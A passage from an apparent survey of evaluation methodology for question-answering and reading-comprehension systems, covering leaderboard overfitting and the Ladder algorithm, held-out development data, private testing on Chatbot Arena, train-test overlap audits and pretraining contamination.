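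The attack doesn't transfer directly to extractive question answering, because a randomly chosen span is almost never right. But a developer who combines real systems according to their test scores does something similar on a smaller scale.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give participants less feedback. Their algorithm, the Ladder, treats each new submission as follows:

1. Compute its score on the hidden set, without showing it to anyone.
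2. If the score beats the participant's published best by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step. This is the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Suppose the step is one point and the published best is 60. A submission that scores 60.7 gets the reply "60". One that scores 61.4 gets "61", which becomes the new best. A third that scores 61.9 also gets "61", because it needed more than 62 to set a new best.

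With this step, the published score can rise only about a hundred times, however many submissions there are. From every other submission, the participant learns only that it was not clearly better. This limits how many different courses an adaptive participant's work can take, so a standard statistical bound can cover every system the participant might have submitted.

Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n hidden examples, the error in the best published score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, their attack produces an error of order √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by 10 and the bound by less than 1.3. Both formulas omit constants, so neither gives the error in points for a particular test.

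A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it from the data. The margin is s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the old best. If exactly one of the two submissions is right on 20% of the questions in a 1,500-question test, the margin is about 1.2 points.

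They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the top ten changed only by a few swaps. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that overfitting hasn't distorted. It doesn't show how often contests have enough overfitting to need the Ladder.

The Ladder also has weaknesses. A participant with several accounts gets more feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small, which is a concern for a corpus like QAST.

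For a test with many corpora, it seems best to apply the Ladder to the macro-average and publish the individual scores only when the contest ends. Readers need those scores to interpret the ranking, but releasing twelve scores per submission during the contest would reveal much more about the hidden test than releasing only the average.

### Evidence from Kaggle contests

Overfitting from reuse is less common than theory might suggest. Kaggle divides each hidden test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores should have been higher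 than their private ones.

In most contests, the public and private scores were close. Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the four accuracy-scored contests with the most submissions, one of which had 35,247. Among the top 10% of submissions, the largest systematic difference was about one percentage point. In one of the two contests with such a difference, the private scores were higher, which is the opposite of what overfitting would cause.

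Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had large gaps between public and private test scores. Three of these had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, and a fourth had not divided its data at random. The fifth had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A reading corpus with thousands of questions about a handful of passages would have the same problem. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, far more than any of MRQA's twelve held-out corpora has.

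Blum and Hardt suggest that the gaps may be small because people who use the test only to check whether their latest system is well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of contests, accepts that reuse was not the main problem and calls the finding deeply surprising. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) stresses the risk of reuse, but some of its main examples are the contests with the largest gaps, which are weak evidence about the typical contest.

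Evidence on language tasks is thinner. Researchers who rebuilt SQuAD's test set found no adaptive overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports the results of rerunning submissions to a public document-ranking leaderboard on 45 private queries. The leading public submission came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, but 45 queries are too few to tell overfitting from chance. Roelofs and colleagues leave open whether contests on CodaLab follow the same pattern as those on Kaggle.

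The Kaggle results also come from public and private data that were mostly random halves of one set. We can learn from them that a score on one half usually holds up on the other, but not whether a system tuned on one corpus will keep its advantage on another.

### Which data to use for development

Developers need data for choosing settings, such as how long to train. In a test on unseen corpora, they can use examples from the training corpora, leave out one training corpus at a time, or use labelled examples from the held-out corpora. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares these three options on seven collections of images. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and the paper holds out one at a time.

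They tried twenty random settings for each of nine training methods and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table compares ordinary training with IRM, a method that looks for features that relate to the answer in the same way in every domain. In Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits, the relation between image and label changes between domains. The figures are accuracy on the held-out domains.

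| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, all seven | IRM, all seven | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the held-out domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM scores below ordinary training when settings are chosen using the training domains, and slightly above it when they are chosen using the held-out domain. On Colored MNIST, switching to the held-out domain for this choice alone raises IRM's score by 18 points. Without Colored MNIST, ordinary training averages 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 under the three ways of choosing settings, so the differences are usually modest. But a comparison is unfair if one method's developers used examples from the held-out domain and another's did not. Gulrajani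 and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers clearly label results that relied on the held-out domain and limit access to it. They scored each method on it at most twenty times.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) reports a more serious case in VQA-CP, a test of questions about images. VQA-CP divides the data so that answers common in training for a given type of question are rare in the test. It has no development set, and almost all later researchers used the test set to choose their settings.

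Teney and colleagues built a system that ignores the image and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, while the best published method in their comparison got 73%. It got almost no open-ended questions right.

They also trained a network with a penalty for giving the right answer when the image had been swapped for a random one. Raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 12 increased the overall test score from 51.2 to 55.4, so anyone choosing between the two weights by that score would have picked 12. But the higher weight lowered the score on open questions from 46.0 to 44.2 and on data like the training set from 59.3 to 54.2.

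The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to reading comprehension, because both studies used images and VQA-CP's reversed answers are an artificial arrangement that a span predictor could hardly exploit. The same mechanism still applies, since reading systems have settings that interact with a corpus's conventions. A developer who notices that a held-out corpus has short reference answers can cap the length of every prediction and gain F1 without the system reading any better. Teney and colleagues point out that this risk is greater than with ordinary test sets, because the best settings for the test may be far from those for the training data.

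MRQA allows a rough check for overfitting to development data, because teams could score their systems on the development data for the six known held-out corpora as often as they liked. All four XLNet systems scored 0.8 to 1.6 points lower on the test questions than on the development data. Of the other systems, only CLER scored lower, by 0.2. This could be a sign of overfitting, but the evidence is weak. Fisch and colleagues report that the BERT-Large baseline rose from 57.1 on the development data to 57.4 on the test questions, but the repository gives a development score of 58.7, which would mean a fall of 1.3.

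D-Net led that baseline by 11.5 points on the six known corpora and by 10.0 on the six hidden ones. Even if tuning caused the whole 1.5-point difference, most of the lead remained on corpora the team could not have tuned for.

Developers can reasonably use examples from the training corpora for everyday decisions and a separate group of corpora for a small, counted number of larger decisions. The final test then uses corpora that played no part in either kind of decision. If only two groups are available, it helps to have several corpora in the second. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends multiple test domains because settings are harder to fit to several domains at once.

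### Development and unseen suites for language models

Developers of open language models now separate whole groups of benchmarks in a similar way. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of models trained to follow instructions, has a development suite for making decisions and an unseen suite used only on the final models. Both suites cover every main skill except safety, which is only in the development suite. For example, MMLU tests knowledge during development, and the harder MMLU-Pro and GPQA test it at the end.

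The project's researchers also designed the prompts for the unseen suite independently. This matters because a prompt can change a score more than training does. On a set of mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 18.0 with a prompt of worked examples and 45.9 with one that explained the task and asked for reasoning. With the same change of prompt, the score of an older Tulu model built on Llama 3.1 fell from 21.7 to 13.6.

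The unseen tasks differ from the others in difficulty and prompting, so the gap between a model's averages on the two suites is a poor measure of overfitting. A better measure is whether the model's lead over its rivals shrinks on the unseen suite. As *Tulu 3* acknowledges, this comparison is also imperfect because the developers of closed models may have trained on either suite.

Reading comprehension has only a small place in these suites. *Tulu 3* includes DROP in its development suite, but the closest equivalent in its unseen suite is a few reading sections from admissions exams. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses 43 tasks for development and holds out four: MMLU Pro, DeepMind Math, the coding test LBPP, and the reasoning problems in BBH. None of the four is a reading comprehension corpus, so a good result on them is evidence of general ability but only weak evidence that a model can answer questions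 about unfamiliar passages.

A benchmark can also be held out for one model and used to develop another. BBH was a development task in *Tulu 3* but was held out in *Olmo 3*. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) kept TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, out of development decisions for its base models. When the team later trained the 13-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, its GSM8K score was disappointing, so they trained it further on the GSM8K training set. GSM8K was therefore held out for the base model but not for the finished one. A report should name the model and the stage of training for which each test was held out.

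### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Fresh questions alone don't prevent developers from choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the rating they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

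To test how much this could raise a rating, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, so the difference is well within chance, but a company that can withdraw the lower rating can keep the higher one. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, a gap that may combine chance with a real difference in quality.

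Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is persuasive whoever ran it. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit private versions, for example to three at a time per company. Both rules would suit a hidden reading test. If all the scores are published, readers can at least use the number of attempts to estimate how inflated the scores are.

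Singh and colleagues also point out that companies that host their own models receive every prompt sent to those models. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. A company could similarly raise its score on a hidden reading test by saving the questions and training on them.

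### Retiring a hidden test

Organisers should decide in advance how many scores they will report and when they will retire the test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports as a slow leak. It gives the example of the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle contest that by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 systems all had a true score of 60% and made independent errors, the best result on 100 tasks would be almost 19 points too high. Real submissions are far from independent, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller, but 100 tasks are still too few for 10,000 score reports.

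A test can also lose its protection in stages, and each stage changes what later scores mean.

| What has become public | How to treat later scores |
|---|---|
| The names of the corpora | As scores on known held-out corpora, whose conventions developers may have studied |
| The questions | As scores on questions that developers may have answered by hand or trained on |
| The answers | As development results, unless the system is demonstrably older than the release |

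MRQA's six hidden corpora stopped being hidden when the organisers named them in 2019. They are still useful as held-out corpora, but nobody can repeat the original test with them. For language models, published test material may also have been in the pretraining text.

If organisers kept some questions in reserve and never reported scores on them, they can measure how much reuse has inflated a test's scores before retiring it. They score the leading systems once on the reserved questions and compare the results with the published scores. With 1,500 questions in each part, the 95% margin on the difference for one system is about 3.5 points at 60% accuracy, which is too wide to detect the inflation expected from twenty systems. Averaging over twelve such corpora narrows the margin to about one point.

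Once the test is retired, the organisers should release the questions, the answers and every score they gave out, including those of withdrawn systems. Outsiders can then check the labels and look for overlap. Later papers should give the release date and put scores from before and after that date in separate tables.

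## Finding overlap between training and held-out corpora

A held-out corpus can contain questions nearly identical to ones in the training corpora. One DROP question asks which kind of household was second most common in a place, and the answer is "non-families". SQuAD has nearly the same question about a different place, with a nearly identical census sentence and the same answer. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, found the pair by comparing DROP with their system's training corpora. Hartill (2024), in *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, counts a question as unseen if its dataset is disjoint from the training datasets. The DROP question meets that definition, but a system trained on SQuAD could answer it from memory.

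### Kinds of overlap

Corpora that draw on the same source may share passages. Fisch and colleagues list Wikipedia as the source for SQuAD, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and DROP, so two of these could easily contain the same paragraph. A system tested on new questions about a paragraph it trained on still has to read, but it may already have learned which names and dates in the paragraph make good answers. Splitting a single corpus by article doesn't fully prevent this overlap either. Hartill and colleagues found a SQuAD development question about Élie Metchnikoff's theory of immunity that also appears, reworded, in the training set with the same passage and answer.

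A near-duplicate question is more serious than a shared answer alone, because a system can repeat the answer it learned without reading the passage. When only the answer is shared, the system may favour "France" because it was often right in training, but it still has to work out that "France" is the answer to this question.

Shared templates are harder to notice because the names in them change. Levy and colleagues' questions are one example, and 2Wiki is another. According to *ConRAG* (2026), some 2Wiki questions rest on 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. A system trained on such questions has already been exposed to the rules, even if every name in the test is new. This exposure can matter a great deal, since Levy and colleagues' system did far worse on relations it had not trained on.

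Overlap can also lower a score. If a test question resembles a training question but has a different answer, the system may give the training answer. Hartill and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing near-duplicate MuSiQue questions from training improved a system's results on such test questions.

### Corpora built from other corpora

The easiest overlap to find is the kind that a corpus's makers describe in their own paper. The table lists five examples.

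| Corpus | Built from | Effect on a claim of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD, plus about 50,000 unanswerable questions | For a system trained on SQuAD, only the unanswerable questions are a new kind of material |
| BoolQ | 13,000 new Google queries and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions | The test questions are new, but Natural Questions has the same source and collection procedure |
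| CoQA | Passages from MCTest, RACE, CNN and other sources, with new questions | The questions are new, but the passages may be familiar |
| ComplexWebQuestions | WebQuestionsSP, a cleaned version of WebQuestions | The system may already have learned a short list that contains the answer |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Levy and colleagues' corpus | The system may have trained on the separate steps, so mainly their combination is new |

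Sen and Saffari describe the link between the two versions of SQuAD. *BoolQ* (2019) borrowed 3,000 questions from another corpus and limited the effect of this overlap by putting them all in the training split.

CoQA has 127,000 questions, but adding it to MRQA's training corpora would risk training a system on passages from two of the corpora MRQA holds out, RACE and MCTest. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) took 1,911 of its passages from the school exams in RACE and 750 from the children's stories in MCTest.

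In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) built ComplexWebQuestions from WebQuestionsSP's 4,737 simple questions, each paired with a database query. A program added conditions to these queries and used 687 templates to add matching words to the questions, which crowdworkers then rewrote. For example, the program added "produced by Erwin Stoff" to a question about the films Robert Pattinson has starred in, and a crowdworker rewrote it as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?"

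The added condition only narrows the list of correct answers. Another type of question, which makes up 45% of the corpus, replaces a name with a description and leaves the answers unchanged. In both cases, the answer to the complex question also answers the simple one, so a system that has memorised Pattinson's films from WebQuestions has only a few candidates to choose from. *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020) traces the same lineage from WebQuestions through WebQuestionsSP, so searching a list of training corpora for "WebQuestionsSP" would not be enough to rule out overlap.

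*MuSiQue* combines existing questions into longer ones. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" joins "Who was the first President of Namibia?" to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed the split so that training and test questions share no sub-question, supporting paragraph or answer to a sub-question. This prevents overlap with MuSiQue's own training set, but not with the five corpora that supplied the sub-questions. Jin and colleagues, for example, trained their search agents on Natural Questions, one of those five, and labelled MuSiQue out-of-domain. A good score on MuSiQue is evidence that a system can combine steps, but weaker evidence that it can carry out each step on unfamiliar material.

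Published splits are also worth rechecking, because they can overlap even when they were designed not to. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) excludes 22 of MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions because they match a development question or sub-question. These are about 0.1% of the training set, too few to affect most results.

### Repeated questions in three open-domain corpora

Most of what we know about the effect of repeated questions comes from open-domain question answering, where the system gets a question without a passage. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared the training and test sets of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The questions had been split at random, and none of the corpora had exact duplicates.

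Lewis and colleagues counted a test answer as repeated if any of its accepted forms also occurred as an answer in the training data, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Finding repeated questions required human judgment, so for each of 1,000 test questions per corpus, three experts looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing.

| Corpus | Test questions with a near-duplicate in training | Test questions with a repeated answer |
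|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA has a higher rate of repeated answers partly because it accepts more forms of each answer, an average of 13.7 per question compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. In a sample of 100 pairs of near-duplicate questions, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required recognizing a paraphrase, and 5 required more than that. In one of the harder pairs, one question asks for the island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, and the other asks for the English island that shares its name with a folk-rock band and where Aidan founded a monastery.

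The researchers then broke down the scores of several systems by type of overlap. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions. The first two systems search Wikipedia before answering. The next two are closed-book, meaning they answer from what they learned in training. The last returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
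|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART gets over two-thirds of the repeated questions right but almost none of those with a new answer. Its overall score is slightly below that of the system that only looks up old questions. We can estimate how much each group contributes to the overall score by multiplying the group's score by its share of the test. For BART, the repeated questions contribute 0.325 × 67.6 = 22.0 points, about 83% of its overall score of 26.5. For Fusion-in-Decoder, they contribute 23.2 points, or 45%.

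The gap between systems also depends on overlap. Fusion-in-Decoder leads T5 by 14.8 points overall and by 25.1 where neither the question nor the answer is repeated, but trails it by 5.9 on repeated questions. The overall gap therefore understates how much better Fusion-in-Decoder is at answering new questions.

The fall from 71.3 to 34.5 can't be attributed entirely to memorization, because the groups contain different questions. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are rarer in the group without overlap. Some questions in that group would probably be harder for any system, whatever its training data.

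These results also concern overlap within a single corpus and systems that receive no passage, so we can't subtract similar amounts from reading comprehension scores on held-out corpora. A system given the passage can look for the answer there, and two corpora by different makers should normally share fewer questions than two random parts of the same corpus.

### Overlap when the passage is supplied

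Overlap can still be a problem when the system is given the passage. Trivedi and colleagues tested this by replacing their careful split of MuSiQue with an ordinary random one, keeping the training set the same size. They trained three versions of a reading system and measured the F1 of their answers. One version received the question and all 20 paragraphs, one could use only a single paragraph, and one received the paragraphs without the question.

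| Split | Question and all paragraphs | One paragraph only | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 42.3 | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| Random | 87.3 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

MuSiQue reuses many answers and paragraphs, with only 4,132 different final answers among its 24,814 questions, so a random split puts many of the same ones in both the training and test sets. With such a split, a system that never saw the question scored 69.5, presumably because it had learned that certain paragraphs go with certain answers. Some of the gap between the two splits may come from their different test questions, but that can hardly explain how a system does so well without seeing the question.

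This case is extreme, because few corpora reuse material as much as MuSiQue does. But it shows that a score of 87 on a reading test can be almost no evidence of reading if the training data contains the same combinations of passage and answer.

### Overlap between corpora

Hartill and colleagues studied the situation closest to a held-out test, in which a system trains on some reading corpora and answers questions from others. Their system was based on BART, which did badly on new questions in Lewis and colleagues' study. They trained it on UnifiedQA's original mixture, which includes SQuAD, RACE and BoolQ.

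To find overlap, they used a network that turns text into vectors and computed a similarity score for each pair of held-out example e and training example t:

sim(e, t) = 100 × [cos(e_q, t_q) + cos(e_a, t_a)] / 2

Here e_q and t_q are vectors for the question together with its passage, e_a and t_a are vectors for the answer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The pair about "non-families" scores 94.40. Its answers are identical, so their cosine is 1, and the cosine for the questions and passages must be about 0.89.

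The researchers then needed a threshold below which a system was very unlikely to have memorised the answer. In each held-out corpus, they inspected the ten most similar pairs below a possible threshold, and they raised the threshold step by step until enough examples remained. At 60, they still found no pair that would let a system answer from memory. The lowest-scoring pair that looked memorisable scored well above 60.

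This threshold is deliberately strict. Identical answers contribute 50 points by themselves, so the questions and passages need a cosine of only 0.2 to bring the total to 60. The threshold therefore excludes many examples that have a common answer but no real duplicate. Small numbers caused so many of these exclusions that Hartill and colleagues first removed every DROP question with a numeric answer. They also removed over 800 exact duplicates within DROP's development set.

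That left 3,277 DROP examples, of which 867 scored below 60 against every training example. As a further precaution, they kept only the 652 whose answer shared no words with the answer of the most similar training example. A system is unlikely to have memorised these 652. The other 80% are a mixture of real overlap and false alarms.

Hartill and colleagues compared two systems on the same examples. Comparing one system's scores on the 652 and on the rest would have raised the same problem as in Lewis and colleagues' study, since the two groups may differ in difficulty. The second system had the same training as the first, plus two synthetic datasets for practising simple numerical reasoning. Both had the same pretraining, so anything memorised from it should affect both scores about equally. The researchers trained each system three times and averaged the F1 scores.

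| Held-out corpus | All examples: before → after | Examples unlikely to be memorised | Their F1: before → after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 40.2 → 46.5 | 652 | 41.7 → 45.5 | 0.5 to 7.0 |
| DROP-CS | 32.0 → 38.2 | 110 | 38.5 → 42.2 | −3.6 to 10.9 |
| ROPES | 41.2 → 51.9 | 197 | 41.9 → 52.6 | 4.8 to 16.7 |
| NewsQA | 57.3 → 56.6 | 759 | 53.4 → 51.4 | −5.8 to 1.8 |

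On the examples unlikely to be memorised, F1 rose by a relative 9.0% on DROP (about 4 points) and 25.7% on ROPES (about 11 points). Scores did not change significantly on NewsQA, which needs little numerical reasoning, or on three multiple-choice corpora. One would expect this pattern if the extra data taught a skill. The gain on DROP was smaller than the 6.3 points on all examples, so memorisation may have contributed to the larger gain, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

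The gain on ROPES is better evidence of generalisation than the gain on DROP. DROP's examples were held out, but the synthetic training data was designed to improve scores on DROP, and part of it uses similar vocabulary, with questions such as which football team had the fewest field goal yards. ROPES questions are about cause and effect in everyday and scientific situations, so the gain there is more surprising, although it is based on only 197 examples.

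On DROP and ROPES, the first system did about as well on the examples unlikely to be memorised as on all examples. On NewsQA, it scored about four points lower on the examples unlikely to be memorised. BART with a passage therefore shows nothing like the fall to 0.8 seen in BART without one. The difference in difficulty between groups could be hiding a small effect of memory, but probably not a large one.

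### What each search method misses

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) identifies direct string comparison as the most common way to measure overlap. A typical version looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that occur in both the training data and the test. It is fast, exactly repeatable, and good at finding copied passages, but it misses paraphrases, even very slight ones. For example, Lewis and colleagues list "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" as a test question and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" as its training duplicate. The longest run the two share is six words, so a search for runs of eight would miss the pair.

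Searching for shorter runs of words would catch more overlap, but it would also match many unrelated questions that begin "what is the name of the". In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor found leakage between training and test data in several other language tasks. According to Hartill and colleagues, they compared examples by the words each contained, ignoring order. This method finds rearranged questions but misses synonyms.

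Embedding search, which Hartill and colleagues used, compares vectors and can match questions that have few words in common. Its main weakness is that similar questions can have different answers. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, give the example of a Natural Questions item about who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government, whose nearest training question is about who heads the executive branch of "the government". Hartill and colleagues' method scored two questions about different football matches at 88, and both matches ended 3–0.

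Embedding search can probably miss duplicates too. When one vector represents both a question and a long passage, most of the embedded text comes from the passage, so a repeated question with a different passage could get a low similarity score. Searching for questions and passages separately seems safer.

Similarity scores also have no fixed meaning. Kambhatla and colleagues measured how close a test example is to training data by averaging its cosine similarity to the five nearest training examples:

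InsSim(x) = [sim(x, x₁) + … + sim(x, x₅)] / 5

With general-purpose vectors, the average similarity score was 0.64 for SQuAD 2.0 and 0.72 for Natural Questions. With vectors from a network trained on the task, the averages were 0.90 and 0.98. A threshold chosen for one network is therefore meaningless for another. The scores also rise with the size of the training set, since a larger set is more likely to contain something similar. With only 1,000 training examples, the general-purpose averages were 0.47 and 0.48. With full training sets, Natural Questions scores higher even though its set is smaller. A likely reason is that Google users often ask the same things.

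People are better at judging whether two questions ask for the same thing, but they can only judge the pairs they see. Lewis and colleagues' experts saw training questions with similar answers, so they would have missed a duplicate whose recorded answer was worded quite differently. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample of 100, and sampling 1,000 questions gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) also used annotators to verify proposed pairs, such as questions asking who "got" and who "won" the first Nobel Prize in physics.

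The three methods therefore work best together, with automatic searches proposing pairs and people deciding which are real duplicates.

### An overlap audit

1. Trace each corpus to its sources. Read its paper and note where the passages, questions, answers and any templates came from, then do the same for the corpora it borrowed from. Include synthetic training data, and note whether its makers designed it with a held-out corpus in mind.

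2. Search for exact matches of passages and questions, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Look for duplicates within the held-out corpus as well, because they give some questions extra weight.

3. For each held-out example, collect the nearest training examples by shared n-grams and by embeddings of the question and of the passage. Add the training questions that have the same answer. First try the search on a corpus with known duplicates. Hartill and colleagues did this with the training and test sets of the same corpora, and identical pairs scored close to 100.

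4. Have people check pairs at several levels of similarity, including pairs below the threshold. If none of 100 randomly chosen pairs below it is a duplicate, the true rate is probably under 3%. With 3,000 such examples, that could still mean up to 90 duplicates.

5. Put every held-out example in one group: near-duplicate question, shared passage with a new question, shared answer only, or no overlap found. Use the first group that applies, and publish the labels so that others can use them with new systems.

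6. Report the score and number of examples for each group, alongside the score for the whole corpus. A single percentage for overlap is not enough, since a corpus with many shared answers and one with many repeated questions could have the same figure.

The most reliable comparison is between two systems on the same group of questions. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) reports separate results for questions without answer overlap because some of the systems it compares had trained on labelled questions and could have memorised them, while others had not. If one system's lead disappears on questions without overlap, memorisation is a likely explanation for the lead. If two systems trained on different corpora, each held-out example needs a separate overlap label for each system, and the comparison should use only examples free of overlap for both.

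The group without overlap can be small. With 100 examples and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026) tests a way of generating computer programs, using a test split in which 8.5% of the examples were exact copies of training examples and 74.5% were variants of them. The paper therefore repeats its main comparison under four definitions of overlap. The method still gave a gain of 23.9 points on the 46 examples of one type whose structure was absent from the training splits. Even so, the paper concludes that overlap could have inflated the main result by up to about 12 points or lowered it by about 10.

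Checking the reference answers in the group without overlap also helps. Kambhatla and colleagues examined 100 classification examples whose label differed from that of the nearest training example, and most had an ambiguous or incorrect label. An example can be unusual because someone labelled it wrongly, and a low score on such examples may have little to do with generalisation.

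## When a language model may have seen the test in pretraining

Researchers who fine-tune a system choose the corpora they fine-tune it on, but few of them control what goes into pretraining. In this earlier stage, a developer trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Most of SQuAD's questions and answers have been online since 2016, so a model may have been pretrained on them even if nobody fine-tuned it on SQuAD. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test material in a model's training text.

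OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports a search for runs of words shared between test examples and the pretraining text. The search flagged more than 90% of the examples in SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP. The researchers inspected some of the matches by hand and each time found the passage in the training text but not the question and answer. They concluded that the model had gained only background information.

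### Four cases of contamination

That audit separates two cases that affect a reading score very differently, and there are two more.

| In the training text | Example | What the model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | The Wikipedia paragraph on precipitation | Its facts, and familiarity with its wording |
| The question, without the answer | A web page that lists sample questions | Little, unless it also knows the passage |
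| The question with its answer | A copy of SQuAD's data file | The answer itself |
| Similar practice tasks | Other passages with questions and short answers | The format, the answer conventions and some skill |

Whether a model saw a passage in pretraining matters less in a reading comprehension test than in a test of knowledge, because every system gets the passage during the test and a careful reader can find the same facts there.

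Earlier exposure to the test matters more if the score is meant to measure how well a model reads unfamiliar text, because the model may already know the answer, as with the precipitation question. Familiar passages do little harm to the test for someone who wants answers about Wikipedia articles, but the same score could badly mislead someone with questions about a contract written yesterday.

### How much test material is on the web

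Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for 24 benchmarks. They cut each test entry into overlapping stretches of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and computed

η = stretches that occur somewhere in the text / all stretches.

They call an entry "dirty" if η is at least 80%. For reading comprehension, they searched for the passages but not the questions. The table gives the percentage of dirty passages in samples of 1,000 SQuAD and 500 CoQA entries.

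| Corpus | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl, early 2025 | The next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| CoQA | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

SQuAD's contamination rate differs twelvefold between two successive crawls of similar size, so we cannot infer a model's exposure to SQuAD just from knowing that it trained on "web text". The low rates also underestimate a model's familiarity with the passages. Only 2.8% of SQuAD passages count as dirty in the Pile, even though the Pile includes English Wikipedia, the source of every passage.

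Later edits to the articles could explain much of this. A stretch of 50 characters covers about eight words, so changing one word means about eight overlapping stretches no longer match. In a passage of 120 words, three well-spaced changes affect more than a fifth of the stretches, so the passage no longer counts as dirty even though the model has read nearly all of it.

Xu and colleagues also report that 82.6% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline appear there with both the question and the correct answer. That figure pools all the benchmarks, many of which consist of exam questions. The search for SQuAD covered only passages, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of SQuAD's answers are in DCLM-baseline.

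### Inserting test items on purpose

Finding test material in the training text does not show how much that material raised a score. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured this by training models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on text into which they had inserted test items. They removed existing copies, then randomly assigned each item a number of insertions, from 0 to 256. Because the assignment was random, the inserted items were not systematically easier than the others. They also trained matching models on the same text without the insertions.

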